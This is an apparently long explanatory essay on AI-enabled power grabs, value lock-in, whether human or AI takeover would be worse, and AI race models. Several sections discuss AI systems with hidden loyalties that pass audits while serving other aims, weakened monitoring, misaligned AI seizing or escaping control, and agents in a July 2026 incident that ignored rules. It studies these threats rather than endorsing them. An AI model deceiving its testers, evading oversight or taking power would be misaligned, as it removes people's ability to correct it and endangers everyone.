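Noticing a power grab isn't enough to stop it. Venezuela's government removed checks on its power in full view of its opponents, who lost even though they had the head of state in prison at one point. As in the example of the officer, people who see what is happening must also believe that others will resist with them. A warning from one employee may achieve little, but regular public disclosure can show everyone that everyone else knows.

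### Could the plotters lose control too?

Forethought accepts that a group could attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to serve it. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves, which would make the human takeover one stage of an AI takeover.

A coup attempt could make an AI takeover much easier. In Ajeya Cotra's account of how rogue AI agents might gain control, companies and armies gradually come to depend on the agents. A usurper would deliberately speed this up by giving AI systems control of the army, dismissing people who might disobey him, and weakening the monitoring that could reveal his plans. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, he would already have removed most of the people who could stop them.

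Hidden loyalties make this mistake more likely. To deceive auditors, a leader needs systems that behave well in tests while pursuing another aim. But then he can't trust those tests either, and he may not be able to tell a system that is secretly loyal to him from one that is loyal to nobody. Pistillo and colleagues describe how misaligned AI could pass its aims on to the systems it builds, and Forethought expects hidden loyalties to spread the same way.

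This danger might deter a sensible plotter, and Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. Better alignment methods would make an AI takeover less likely, but they would also remove one of the plotter's reasons for caution. That is a good reason to put the safeguards in place before AI becomes reliably obedient.

Some of the safeguards would work against both dangers. For example, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on how the AI was trained. The switch could stop a misaligned system as well as a loyal one, provided the usurper isn't the only person who can use it.

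## Would whoever gains control keep it for good?

Someone who seized power with obedient AI would still have to keep it, and so would a misaligned AI. Even very powerful rulers have usually lasted a few decades at most. If that continues, the first developer might shape the lives of everyone alive today, but the long-run future would depend mostly on later people and events. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, that the result may last for a very long time.

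A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether control lasts. Suppose the first developer's influence halves every 50 years. After 500 years, about a thousandth is left, and the total never exceeds the equivalent of about 72 years of full influence, however long the future is. But if there is a 1% chance that the influence never fades, and civilisation lasts a million years, that chance adds 10,000 years of full influence on average. People who care about the long run can therefore worry about lock-in even if they think it's unlikely, but their conclusion then depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure.

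### What could last

Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Some writers define it more narrowly. According to *what is lock in*, the physicist Jess Riedel means an AGI *singleton* (Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level) whose values never change. The broader definition is more useful because a single country's regime or a single law could also last.

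A ruler, a set of values and an institution can each become permanent without the others. If nobody could remove a dictator, he might stay in power for a thousand years and still change his mind about how to govern. Values can outlast the person who held them, for example if a dying dictator ordered his AI systems to keep enforcing his religion. A constitution that nobody could amend might guarantee elections every four years while voters changed their minds about everything else.

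The last example shows that lock-in can be good. Humanity keeps control only if people can keep revising their decisions, and a permanent right to vote would protect that ability. But it's risky to make much else permanent. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could lock in errors that nobody can see yet. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a state of the world in which many futures remain possible and society can guide itself towards the best ones. Even viatopia would need an enforcer strong enough to stop anyone from closing off those futures, and the enforcer might abuse its power.

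### How regimes have ended

Many regimes have ended because the ruler died. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos to succeed him. Franco died in 1975, and less than two years later Spain held free elections with the new king's support. Franco could not make sure that his heir shared his aims.

AI might solve this problem for a future Franco. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values exactly, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions or perhaps trillions of years. A computer can copy software perfectly, unlike people passing their values on to children and students, and it can also repair damage. Suppose a regime stores its AI's goals in a single file that has a 1% chance of corruption each year. The goals would last about a century on average. If the regime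 instead keeps five copies and replaces any that differ from the majority every year, it loses the goals only when at least three copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 a year with five copies and about one in two billion with eleven.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a flaw in the original, which every copy would share. Exact copying does preserve whatever aims an AI system has, including any its makers failed to notice, so it doesn't need the explicit top goal that Bostrom's argument relied on.

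Identical copies can behave differently, though, because what they read can change what they do, as it did on the agents' message board in July 2026. A regime could keep an untouched copy of its original AI and consult it about hard cases, but after a few centuries that copy would face questions very different from anything in its training.

Succession is even harder for a ruler whose AI is only intent-aligned, meaning that it does what he wants, because after his death it has nobody to obey. An heir may abandon his values, as Juan Carlos abandoned Franco's. The ruler could leave the AI fixed instructions instead, but they would have to cover situations he never imagined. So intent alignment alone would not keep his values in force after he died.

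Rebellion has ended other regimes, as in Romania in December 1989, when the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. AI soldiers obedient enough to be useful in a coup would be much less likely to change sides afterwards, and AI could also watch a whole population for signs of organised opposition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see AI enforcers as a way to keep an institution stable from within, if the enforcers really share its aims.

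Outside rivals ended the Nazi regime after twelve years, and Finnveden and his colleagues don't claim that AI would automatically remove such threats. In their main case, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. Without such an agreement, one power would have to overcome all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons could also protect a dictator within his own country, so it may be much easier for him to make his rule permanent there than worldwide.

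The values of those in power also drift. The last leader of the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev, rose through the Communist Party and then began the reforms that ended its rule. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill suggests that future technology might let people fix their own beliefs. A religious zealot or a party loyalist could choose never to doubt his cause. People who feared softening with age would have a reason to do this. But it would also make them worse at noticing when they were wrong, which could be fatal for a regime that still had enemies.

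### Would there be less disruption?

MacAskill adds that much of what has upset old power structures could disappear. New technology has often upset them, but it would stop doing so at *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. Advanced AI could also forecast much better, so fewer events would surprise a ruler.

But if AI brings a century of technological progress in ten years, a new regime would first have to survive far more disruption than any government has faced. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, important, hard-to-reverse decisions would come quickly, and human institutions would struggle to keep up. A ruler could easily make a fatal mistake before the disruption subsided.

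MacAskill has a partial answer, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A regime could keep power for good by using each period in power to make the next one more secure, even if it couldn't last forever at the start. In an example from *bootstrapping to viatopia*, the leaders of a new world government at first expect to stay in power for only about ten years. If they spend those years developing better surveillance and more reliable enforcers, they may then be able to count on a longer period, and so on.

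Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table shows the chance of survival for three regimes that each face a 10% risk in their first decade.

| Risk in later decades | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| Falls to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 30% |
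| Halves every decade | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime that halves its risk of losing power every decade faces almost nine-tenths of its total risk in the first thirty years. If it survives that long, it will probably last. But some risks, such as an undetected flaw in every copy of its AI, might never fall to zero. A remaining risk of 0.1% per decade would make the regime more likely than not to fall within about 7,000 years, which is longer than recorded history but far short of forever.

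### Has anything lasted that long?

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that lock-in was likely soon, even if AI progressed quickly. He pointed out that important technologies don't necessarily give anyone lasting influence. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well could hardly have done anything with a predictable effect on the world today. Garfinkel found few examples of choices that had lasted even for centuries, apart from those that shaped the major religions. He also thought it would be hard to know what to make permanent, because something that works well now could work badly in a very different world.

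This is good evidence about ordinary institutions, but no past ruler could copy his officials exactly or command an army incapable of rebellion. A first developer could also affect the long run without keeping power. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes lock-in from *path-dependence*, in which early events continue to influence later ones even as things change. Most Mexicans speak Spanish because of a conquest five centuries ago, although the empire behind it is gone and the language has changed. This kind of influence isn't the same as control, since Hernán Cortés could not have predicted modern Mexico.

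MacAskill himself expects much to remain open. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. This is an average over different scenarios. It could mean a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed, or a more certain but partial narrowing. In the second case, the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of outcomes, would shrink by only about 18%. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it does not imply that whoever comes first will settle everything.

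MacAskill thinks that most of this fall will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Sceptics often argue that only catastrophes like these have lasting effects, because the effects of everything else fade over time. MacAskill replies that this doubt also weakens the usual case for preventing an AI takeover. A takeover would leave a civilisation run by AIs, and if values always drifted, theirs would drift too. Someone who believes that an AI's goals would last forever has to explain why a human dictator's goals, enforced by the same kind of AI, would not.

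### Many generations and many powers

How AI arrives also affects how long early choices matter. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, published by Ngo, MacAskill argued that the first AI's goals would be extremely influential if there were a fast transition to a single power. If many generations of AI gradually took over the economy instead, it would be much harder to predict how changing the first systems would affect the last ones.

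If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact, the chance that the original aims survive after 50 generations is only about 8%. With a 99.9% chance per generation, it rises to about 95%. A single power could take the time to test every new generation thoroughly, or stop building new ones when it was satisfied. Competing companies would have less time for testing, and a company that stopped would fall behind.

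One reader replied that neither path is clearly easier to steer. To steer a fast transition, somebody would have to know when and where it was coming and solve alignment in time. In a slow one, developers might sometimes be able to choose between two methods that were about equally useful but differed greatly in safety. If nearly every developer adopted the safer method, a small group of researchers could have a lasting effect without holding power.

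Competition also makes it harder to keep values fixed. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson, who disputes MacAskill's account, quotes him as saying that a single worldwide value system would face much less pressure to change. As long as there are several systems, some will attract more immigrants, grow faster or cope better with new conditions. If one power's rigid rules limit its growth to 2% a year while a rival grows by 3%, the rival's economy will more than double relative to the first power's within a century.

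Competition could also end without conquest. The smaller power might defend itself with nuclear weapons, or the two might agree to leave each other alone and let AI systems monitor the agreement. Several regimes could then become permanent side by side. Without such an agreement, the competition might last, and the future would depend on whatever helped each power keep up with the rest rather than on what the first developer wanted.

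### Can anyone predict effects over such spans?

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century, considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail, but they argue only that lock-in is feasible.

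MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims in his argument: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to start out flexible and become rigid. AI enforcers and exact copying support only the last claim, so society's values could become fixed without anyone having chosen them.

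Predictions about how long a regime would last are easier to defend than predictions about what it would do. An engineer can estimate how often a set of copied files will fail without knowing what is in them. But predicting how a regime would treat people in a million years requires knowing how its AI would interpret its goals in a world nobody can describe. This uncertainty matters much more for a promise to promote human happiness than for a very simple outcome, such as a ban on all political opposition.

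### When early control would last

For a first developer to control the long run, rather than just a few decades, several things would probably have to go its way:

- It overcomes its rivals, reaches a stable agreement with them, or can at least keep them out of its own territory.
- Its AI systems share its aims closely enough to apply them to new situations, and pass them on to their successors.
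- Those systems can do the work of the people who might otherwise rebel or refuse to cooperate.
- It survives the rapid changes that brought it to power.
- It wants its aims to stay fixed, and nobody inside the regime who disagrees can change them.

A misaligned AI that took over would also have to meet most of these conditions. It wouldn't need human helpers, but it would have its own alignment problem, since any more capable system it built might have different goals. It could avoid the problem by never building a better system, but only if no rival was willing to take the risk.

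## How much does it matter who is in control?

Control that lasts for thousands of years could lead to very different futures depending on who has it. The controller might be a misaligned AI, one human ruler, a small committee, one dominant state, or people in general. A useful scale for comparing these futures sets 0 at a future worth nothing, such as an empty universe, and 1 at about the best that people could achieve. MacAskill sets 1 at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future full of suffering would score below 0.

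Karnofsky ranked some of the possibilities in his 2021 Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* He put misaligned AI at the bottom. He put a race between countries with very advanced technology to expand or fight one another just above it, which could leave a single person permanently in charge of much of the galaxy. He preferred that countries negotiate limits in advance, and he thought it would be best to delay every irreversible step until people had worked out together what they wanted. He added that the order could change, since a contest won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could turn out worse than a misaligned AI.

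### A human ruler or an AI?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his article a rough research note.

Davidson starts by comparing an average person with an average AI. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness during their lives. Developers, by contrast, work hard to reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a child. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

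Even if AI systems are kinder than people on average, an AI that seizes power could be worse than a human who does, because those who seize power aren't typical. Suppose kindness has a score, and people average 50 while AI systems average 60. People's scores lie fairly close together, with a standard deviation of 10. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI systems, so their scores have a standard deviation of 30. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and only those who score below 30 seize power, the humans who do so average about 26 and the AI systems about 14.

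Davidson thinks this calculation is too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how kind they are than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI that cares about human welfare might still take over because it thinks it would run things better. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make their AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

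The people most likely to seize power may be vain, ruthless or vengeful. Some might hurt others for pleasure, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to. Davidson also expects that an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too. The main point in the ruler's favour is that many bad people do harm to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world would have less need to.

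Several readers disagreed with Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in comments on its LessWrong version. One expected reinforcement to keep producing unintended goals, as when a system learned to identify rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Others noted that developers were starting to use much more training with automatic rewards. Davidson accepts that this is a problem. Automatic scoring of programming tasks rewards finishing on time and using resources well, and an AI that cared mainly about these might do nothing valuable with the future.

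The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the readers on this point against Davidson, who wrote in early 2025 that current AIs were "really nice and ethical". But the agents showed indifference to the rules rather than cruelty, which fits his view that AI is unlikely to be sadistic.

Another objection is that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. Hardly any capable person wants everyone dead, and as long as people survive, a terrible regime may eventually fall. One commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler with absolute power could replace most of humanity with AI companions he liked better. Both points are speculative, since nobody has ever had that much power. But an AI with strange goals would most likely leave a future worth about 0, while a cruel ruler could leave one worth far less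 than 0.

### Would a future run by AIs be worthless?

Davidson judges AI by human moral standards. Some utilitarians think the AI's own experiences should count too. According to total utilitarianism, the best future is the one with the most well-being, no matter who has it. If AI systems can be conscious, a civilisation of AIs could contain an enormous number of good lives, even if its members wanted things that people find pointless. An AI might get as much pleasure from making a paperclip as many people get from owning an expensive watch.

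These utilitarians don't expect consciousness to be rare. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, and their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. These utilitarians also expect AI trained on human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is worth having.

The utilitarians also don't expect people to do much better by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians, and people who owned obedient AI might spend nearly all of their wealth on themselves and their families. The utilitarians conclude that alignment work could be roughly neutral for someone who cares only about total well-being. It would still be clearly good for anyone who cares about the people alive today or about human survival.

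One reply is that an AI could find brilliant ways to reach its goals without feeling anything. Its civilisation would then have no joy, curiosity or friendship, and would be as worthless as an empty universe. If AIs were conscious, they might suffer, since fear and stress can help get work done.

A stronger reply is that people can wait. If they keep control and later become convinced that a civilisation of AIs would be better, they can still create one, but an AI that has taken over is unlikely to hand control back. Defenders of the argument answer that waiting helps only if people would then choose well, and they see no special reason to trust human values. This is fair, but people would at least choose after learning more about which systems are conscious, which nobody knows now. The case for waiting is also much better if many people share power, because a single ruler could make sure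 that he never changed his mind, leaving people no more able to change course than if an AI had taken over.

People who aren't utilitarians also disagree about this. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future without recognisably human values might contain nothing people now care about. Supporters of a "worthy successor" think that a great future must be radically different from human life today, perhaps even in who lives in it. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes, but they could disagree deeply about what should happen afterwards.

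### Would people come to agree?

People who keep control might still use it badly. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. A society could be wonderful by today's standards and still lose most of the possible value by getting one important thing wrong, such as how it treats digital minds. Their paper *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether people would find this narrow target if they had plenty of time and superintelligent advisers.

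If everyone who reflected reached the right moral view and acted on it, it would hardly matter who was in charge. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed something like this, thinking that even a dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's present agreement about what is good would last in a future with much better technology. People agree about health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what you want will both support building hospitals. Much better technology could let their aims diverge much further. The first might fill the galaxy with minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find nearly worthless.

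Moral progress is also limited evidence of convergence, because people sometimes change their views under pressure. In 1890, when the American government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president said he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other progress happened because mistreated people protested. Chickens can't protest, and neither could digital servants designed never to complain.

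The prospects also depend on whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, superintelligent advisers might discover them, but the facts could be strange and demanding, and people might ignore them or prefer not to know. If there aren't, it's hard to see why people who start with different values would come to share the same ones. Even two people who both wanted to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences were best.

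Wealth could make people more generous, because they might satisfy their selfish wants and still have money left. So far this has happened only to a small extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as a desire to collect as many galaxies as possible.

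If people don't converge, the number of people in control matters. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the best moral view and act on it. A ruler picked at random would have a 0.1% chance of being such a person. A randomly picked committee of 12 would have a 1.2% chance of including at least one, and an assembly of 600 would have a 45% chance. A group of plotters would probably do worse, because people who seize power aren't a random sample. And one good committee member could achieve little if the others outvoted her, unless she had something to offer them.

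### What trade could add

People with different values can often make deals that suit both sides. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar society, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think deals like this, between people who care about doing good and everyone else, are the most likely way to reach a future with most of the possible value. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

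People with different values could threaten each other as well as trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care met their demands. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, so carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied this problem closely.

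Larger groups can gain more from one kind of trade. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, even if they get nothing from it themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Davidson and Mia Taylor, works through an example in which each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

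Here *x* is what the person spends on basic comforts and *y* is what they spend on a private project, such as simulated copies of themselves. *g* is the total everyone spends on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. There is $100 trillion to spend, and the table shows where it goes.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly everything | $0 |
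| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person values a dollar spent on their own project 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, so nobody funds the shared good on their own. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute, the shared good receives $10 billion for each dollar a person gives up. Everyone's satisfaction then rises from 260 to 505, even though their preferences are just as selfish as before.

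A committee of 12 gains far less from pooling its money than all of humanity would. If every member contributes equally, each dollar a member gives puts only $12 toward the shared good, so members would pay for it only if they valued it at least a twelfth as much as their own projects. A dominant state with a billion citizens could gain much more from pooling, but it might choose a national good instead. A citizen who cares about the nation 100 times as much as about humanity would rather fund a national good with a billion compatriots than a global one with 10 billion people.

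Agreement is hard to organise because each person would be even better off if everyone else paid and they didn't. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal is enough to block it. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, many will be tempted to leave it to others. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund goods they have voted for.

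Sharing power widely doesn't help under every assumption. Most people today seem to give away a fairly fixed share of their income, however much good each dollar would do, and for people like that it makes no difference how many share control. If people tire of private spending as they get richer, one ruler could run out of things to buy for himself and spend the rest on shared goods, while billions acting separately would still be spending on themselves. Shared power without coordination could then be worse than a dictatorship. People could also agree on bad goals, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. More speculatively, a dictator might cooperate with similar beings elsewhere in the universe whom he could never meet, because his own choice would be evidence of theirs. He would then have a reason to fund shared goods even with no one on Earth to trade with.

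### A toy model

A simple formula helps show why people who accept the same facts can still have different priorities:

Value = a[sV + (1 − s)W]

- *a* is the chance that people keep control of AI
- *s* is the chance that power is then shared
- *V* is the value of the future if power is shared
- *W* is its value if one ruler or a small group holds power

An AI takeover counts as 0. The numbers in the table are made up, and each row shows how much a ten-percentage-point increase in *a* or *s* would add.

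| a | s | V | W | Total value | Gain from a | Gain from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

With the numbers in the top row, better odds of keeping control are worth slightly more than better odds of sharing power. If a ruler would do almost as well as everyone together, so that *W* is 0.5, better odds of keeping control are worth nearly seven times as much. If *W* is below about 0.14, better odds of sharing power are worth more. The ranking depends heavily on the gap between *V* and *W*, the subject of the arguments about convergence and trade.

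People who put alignment first can reach that view in two ways. Yudkowsky and others who expect developers to fail assign a very low *a*, as in the bottom row. Sharing power matters little if people probably won't have any. Others think the gap between *V* and *W* is small, perhaps because they expect any human ruler to become reasonable eventually.

Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should come before everything else needs an even stronger assumption. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the principle would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. In the toy model, *V* and *W* would then both be near 1, and only *a* could be improved. They reject this assumption. According to the summary *Against Maxipok*, people could also affect which values, institutions and distributions of power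 become locked in.

Those who think the distribution of power matters as much as alignment can accept the top row, but their case is much stronger if an AI takeover isn't worth 0. An 80,000 Hours interview with MacAskill includes the point that a misaligned AI could have many different goals, some much better than others. Suppose Davidson's tentative view is right, and a takeover by AI is worth 0.3 while rule by a small group is worth 0.2. Raising *a* by ten points then adds only 0.01, because it replaces a future worth 0.3 with one worth 0.4 on average. Raising *s* by ten points still adds 0.032. If the chance of sharing power were below 25%, making AI obedient would lower the expected value of the future.

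That uncomfortable result is a good reason to be careful about the 0 in the original formula. Alignment research may also prevent takeovers mostly in cases where developers would otherwise narrowly fail to align an AI. One of the LessWrong commenters suggested that an AI in such a case would be more likely to keep some human values. If so, the takeovers that alignment research prevents would be less bad than the average one, and the gain from preventing them would be smaller.

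MacAskill goes further and thinks that the quality of the future is a bigger problem than survival, which for him includes avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and the future if it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising their value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. In the toy model, improving the future means raising *V* and *W* themselves, although he also suggests sharing power as one way to improve it.

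These figures measure how much better the future could be, not how much anyone can improve it. Nobody knows how to make the future as good as possible, and most proposals for improving it are much vaguer than a plan to stop an AI from escaping. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. He replies that far fewer people work on the quality of the future, so early work may be unusually valuable, but he claims only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority.

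The model also treats *a* and *s* as separate, but real policies often change both. Suppose a government merges all AI projects into one, which raises the chance of keeping control from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of sharing power from 0.5 to 0.3. With *W* at 0.2, the total falls from 0.32 to 0.288, so the merger is a mistake. With *W* at 0.5, it rises from 0.44 to 0.477. Two people could agree on how the merger would change both chances and still disagree about whether to support it, because one expects a better future under a small group.

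### The United States or China?

For most governments, the practical question is which country will build powerful AI first. People who think this matters a great deal, such as Aschenbrenner, usually want it to be the United States. American presidents face elections, courts, a free press and term limits, while China's leaders answer to a single party. If AI makes whoever controls it much more powerful, it seems better for a government that can be voted out to control it first.

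Those who think it matters less can point out that these checks would weaken if AI replaced the officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. A secret project in a democracy might escape the checks altogether. Even a healthy American democracy would represent only about 4% of humanity, and the rest would have no vote in how it used its power. China's firm control over its companies might make it easier for the state to slow them down, but it would also leave very few people in control of the technology.

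The difference in institutions probably makes shared power more likely if the United States builds powerful AI first, but it is very hard to say how much more likely. When Karnofsky asked which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's dominance, he couldn't name any that he felt great about.

Karnofsky distinguished a "competition" frame, which is about who leads, from a "caution" frame, which is about avoiding haste and conflict. He took both seriously but expected people to overrate competition, because they enjoy helping the good guys beat the bad guys and tend to be too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up one's own side can also be exciting and lucrative, which is seldom true of slowing down. His warning now applies to him as well, since he has joined Anthropic, where his wife is co-founder and president, and so has a big financial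 stake in one of the competitors (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*).

The toy model gives a rough idea of how much it might matter which country is first. Suppose the chance that power ends up shared is 50% if the United States is first and 30% if China is, with the other numbers taken from the top row. The future is then worth 0.32 if the United States is first and 0.256 if China is. An all-out effort that raised America's chance of being first from 60% to 80% would add about 0.013 to the future's expected value. If the haste also reduced the chance of keeping control of the AI from 80% to below about 77%, whichever country was first, the effort would do more harm than good.

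## Does racing to be first make control less likely?

Nobody knows how much a race to build powerful AI first would reduce the chance of keeping control of it, because no such race has finished yet. Researchers have studied the question with game theory, which works out what competitors would choose if each wanted the best result for itself, and with experiments in which people play simplified races.

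### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

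A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Under these rules, a careless team can beat a more capable one. Suppose the most capable team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.1. A rival with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.4. The rival wins, and the risk of disaster is 80% rather than 20%.

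When teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that expects this will cut its own precautions. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, and would then succeed with roughly that probability. If the second team stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*. In the example, the gap is 0.3, so with an enmity of 1 the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The most capable team now wins instead of being overtaken by a less careful one, but with a 70% risk of disaster.

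With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1). As long as μ is no greater than *e*, the overall risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The table keeps μ at 1 and compares this case with others in which the teams know less or dislike one another less. (When *e* is below μ, the formula is longer, because a leader with a big enough gap can afford complete safety.)

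| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row. Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability are the safest. A team that knows the race is close has a good reason to cut precautions, but a team without that information would often gain nothing by taking the risk. When enmity is low, knowing rivals' capability as well as one's own can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the two right-hand columns show. If capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can even reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble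 and extra competition makes a weak team less likely to win.

These percentages come from an example and aren't forecasts. They are high because the example lets a team gain as much by dropping its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, so the real trade-off may be smaller. The results are more believable on what raises or lowers the risk than on how large the risk is, and they suggest that building trust between developers would make all of them safer. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams, though that would put more power in fewer hands.

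### The Manhattan Trap

Unlike the teams in this model, states can attack one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examined a race between the United States and China. A commission that advises the US Congress had just recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions they think such a race needs: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

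If China expected an American AI project to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. China would hold back in only a few cases. It might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. It might not know about the project, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or it might think it could win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. If China could steal the work, the United States would lose its lead, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

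If these assumptions are true, the AI would also be harder to control. For the first superintelligence to defeat every army and every rival AI, its abilities would have to grow very fast, so control methods that worked on one version might fail on the next before anyone could replace them. An AI that escaped would, by assumption, be stronger than any force people could send against it.

Even if the project's leaders controlled the AI, they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over China. A race would make a coup easier to prepare by giving the leaders a reason to work quickly and in secret.

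Supporters of racing can avoid these conclusions if they doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage, but then they also have much less reason to race. A better reply is that it matters how large the dangers are. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government might reasonably accept a 1% risk but refuse a 40% one.

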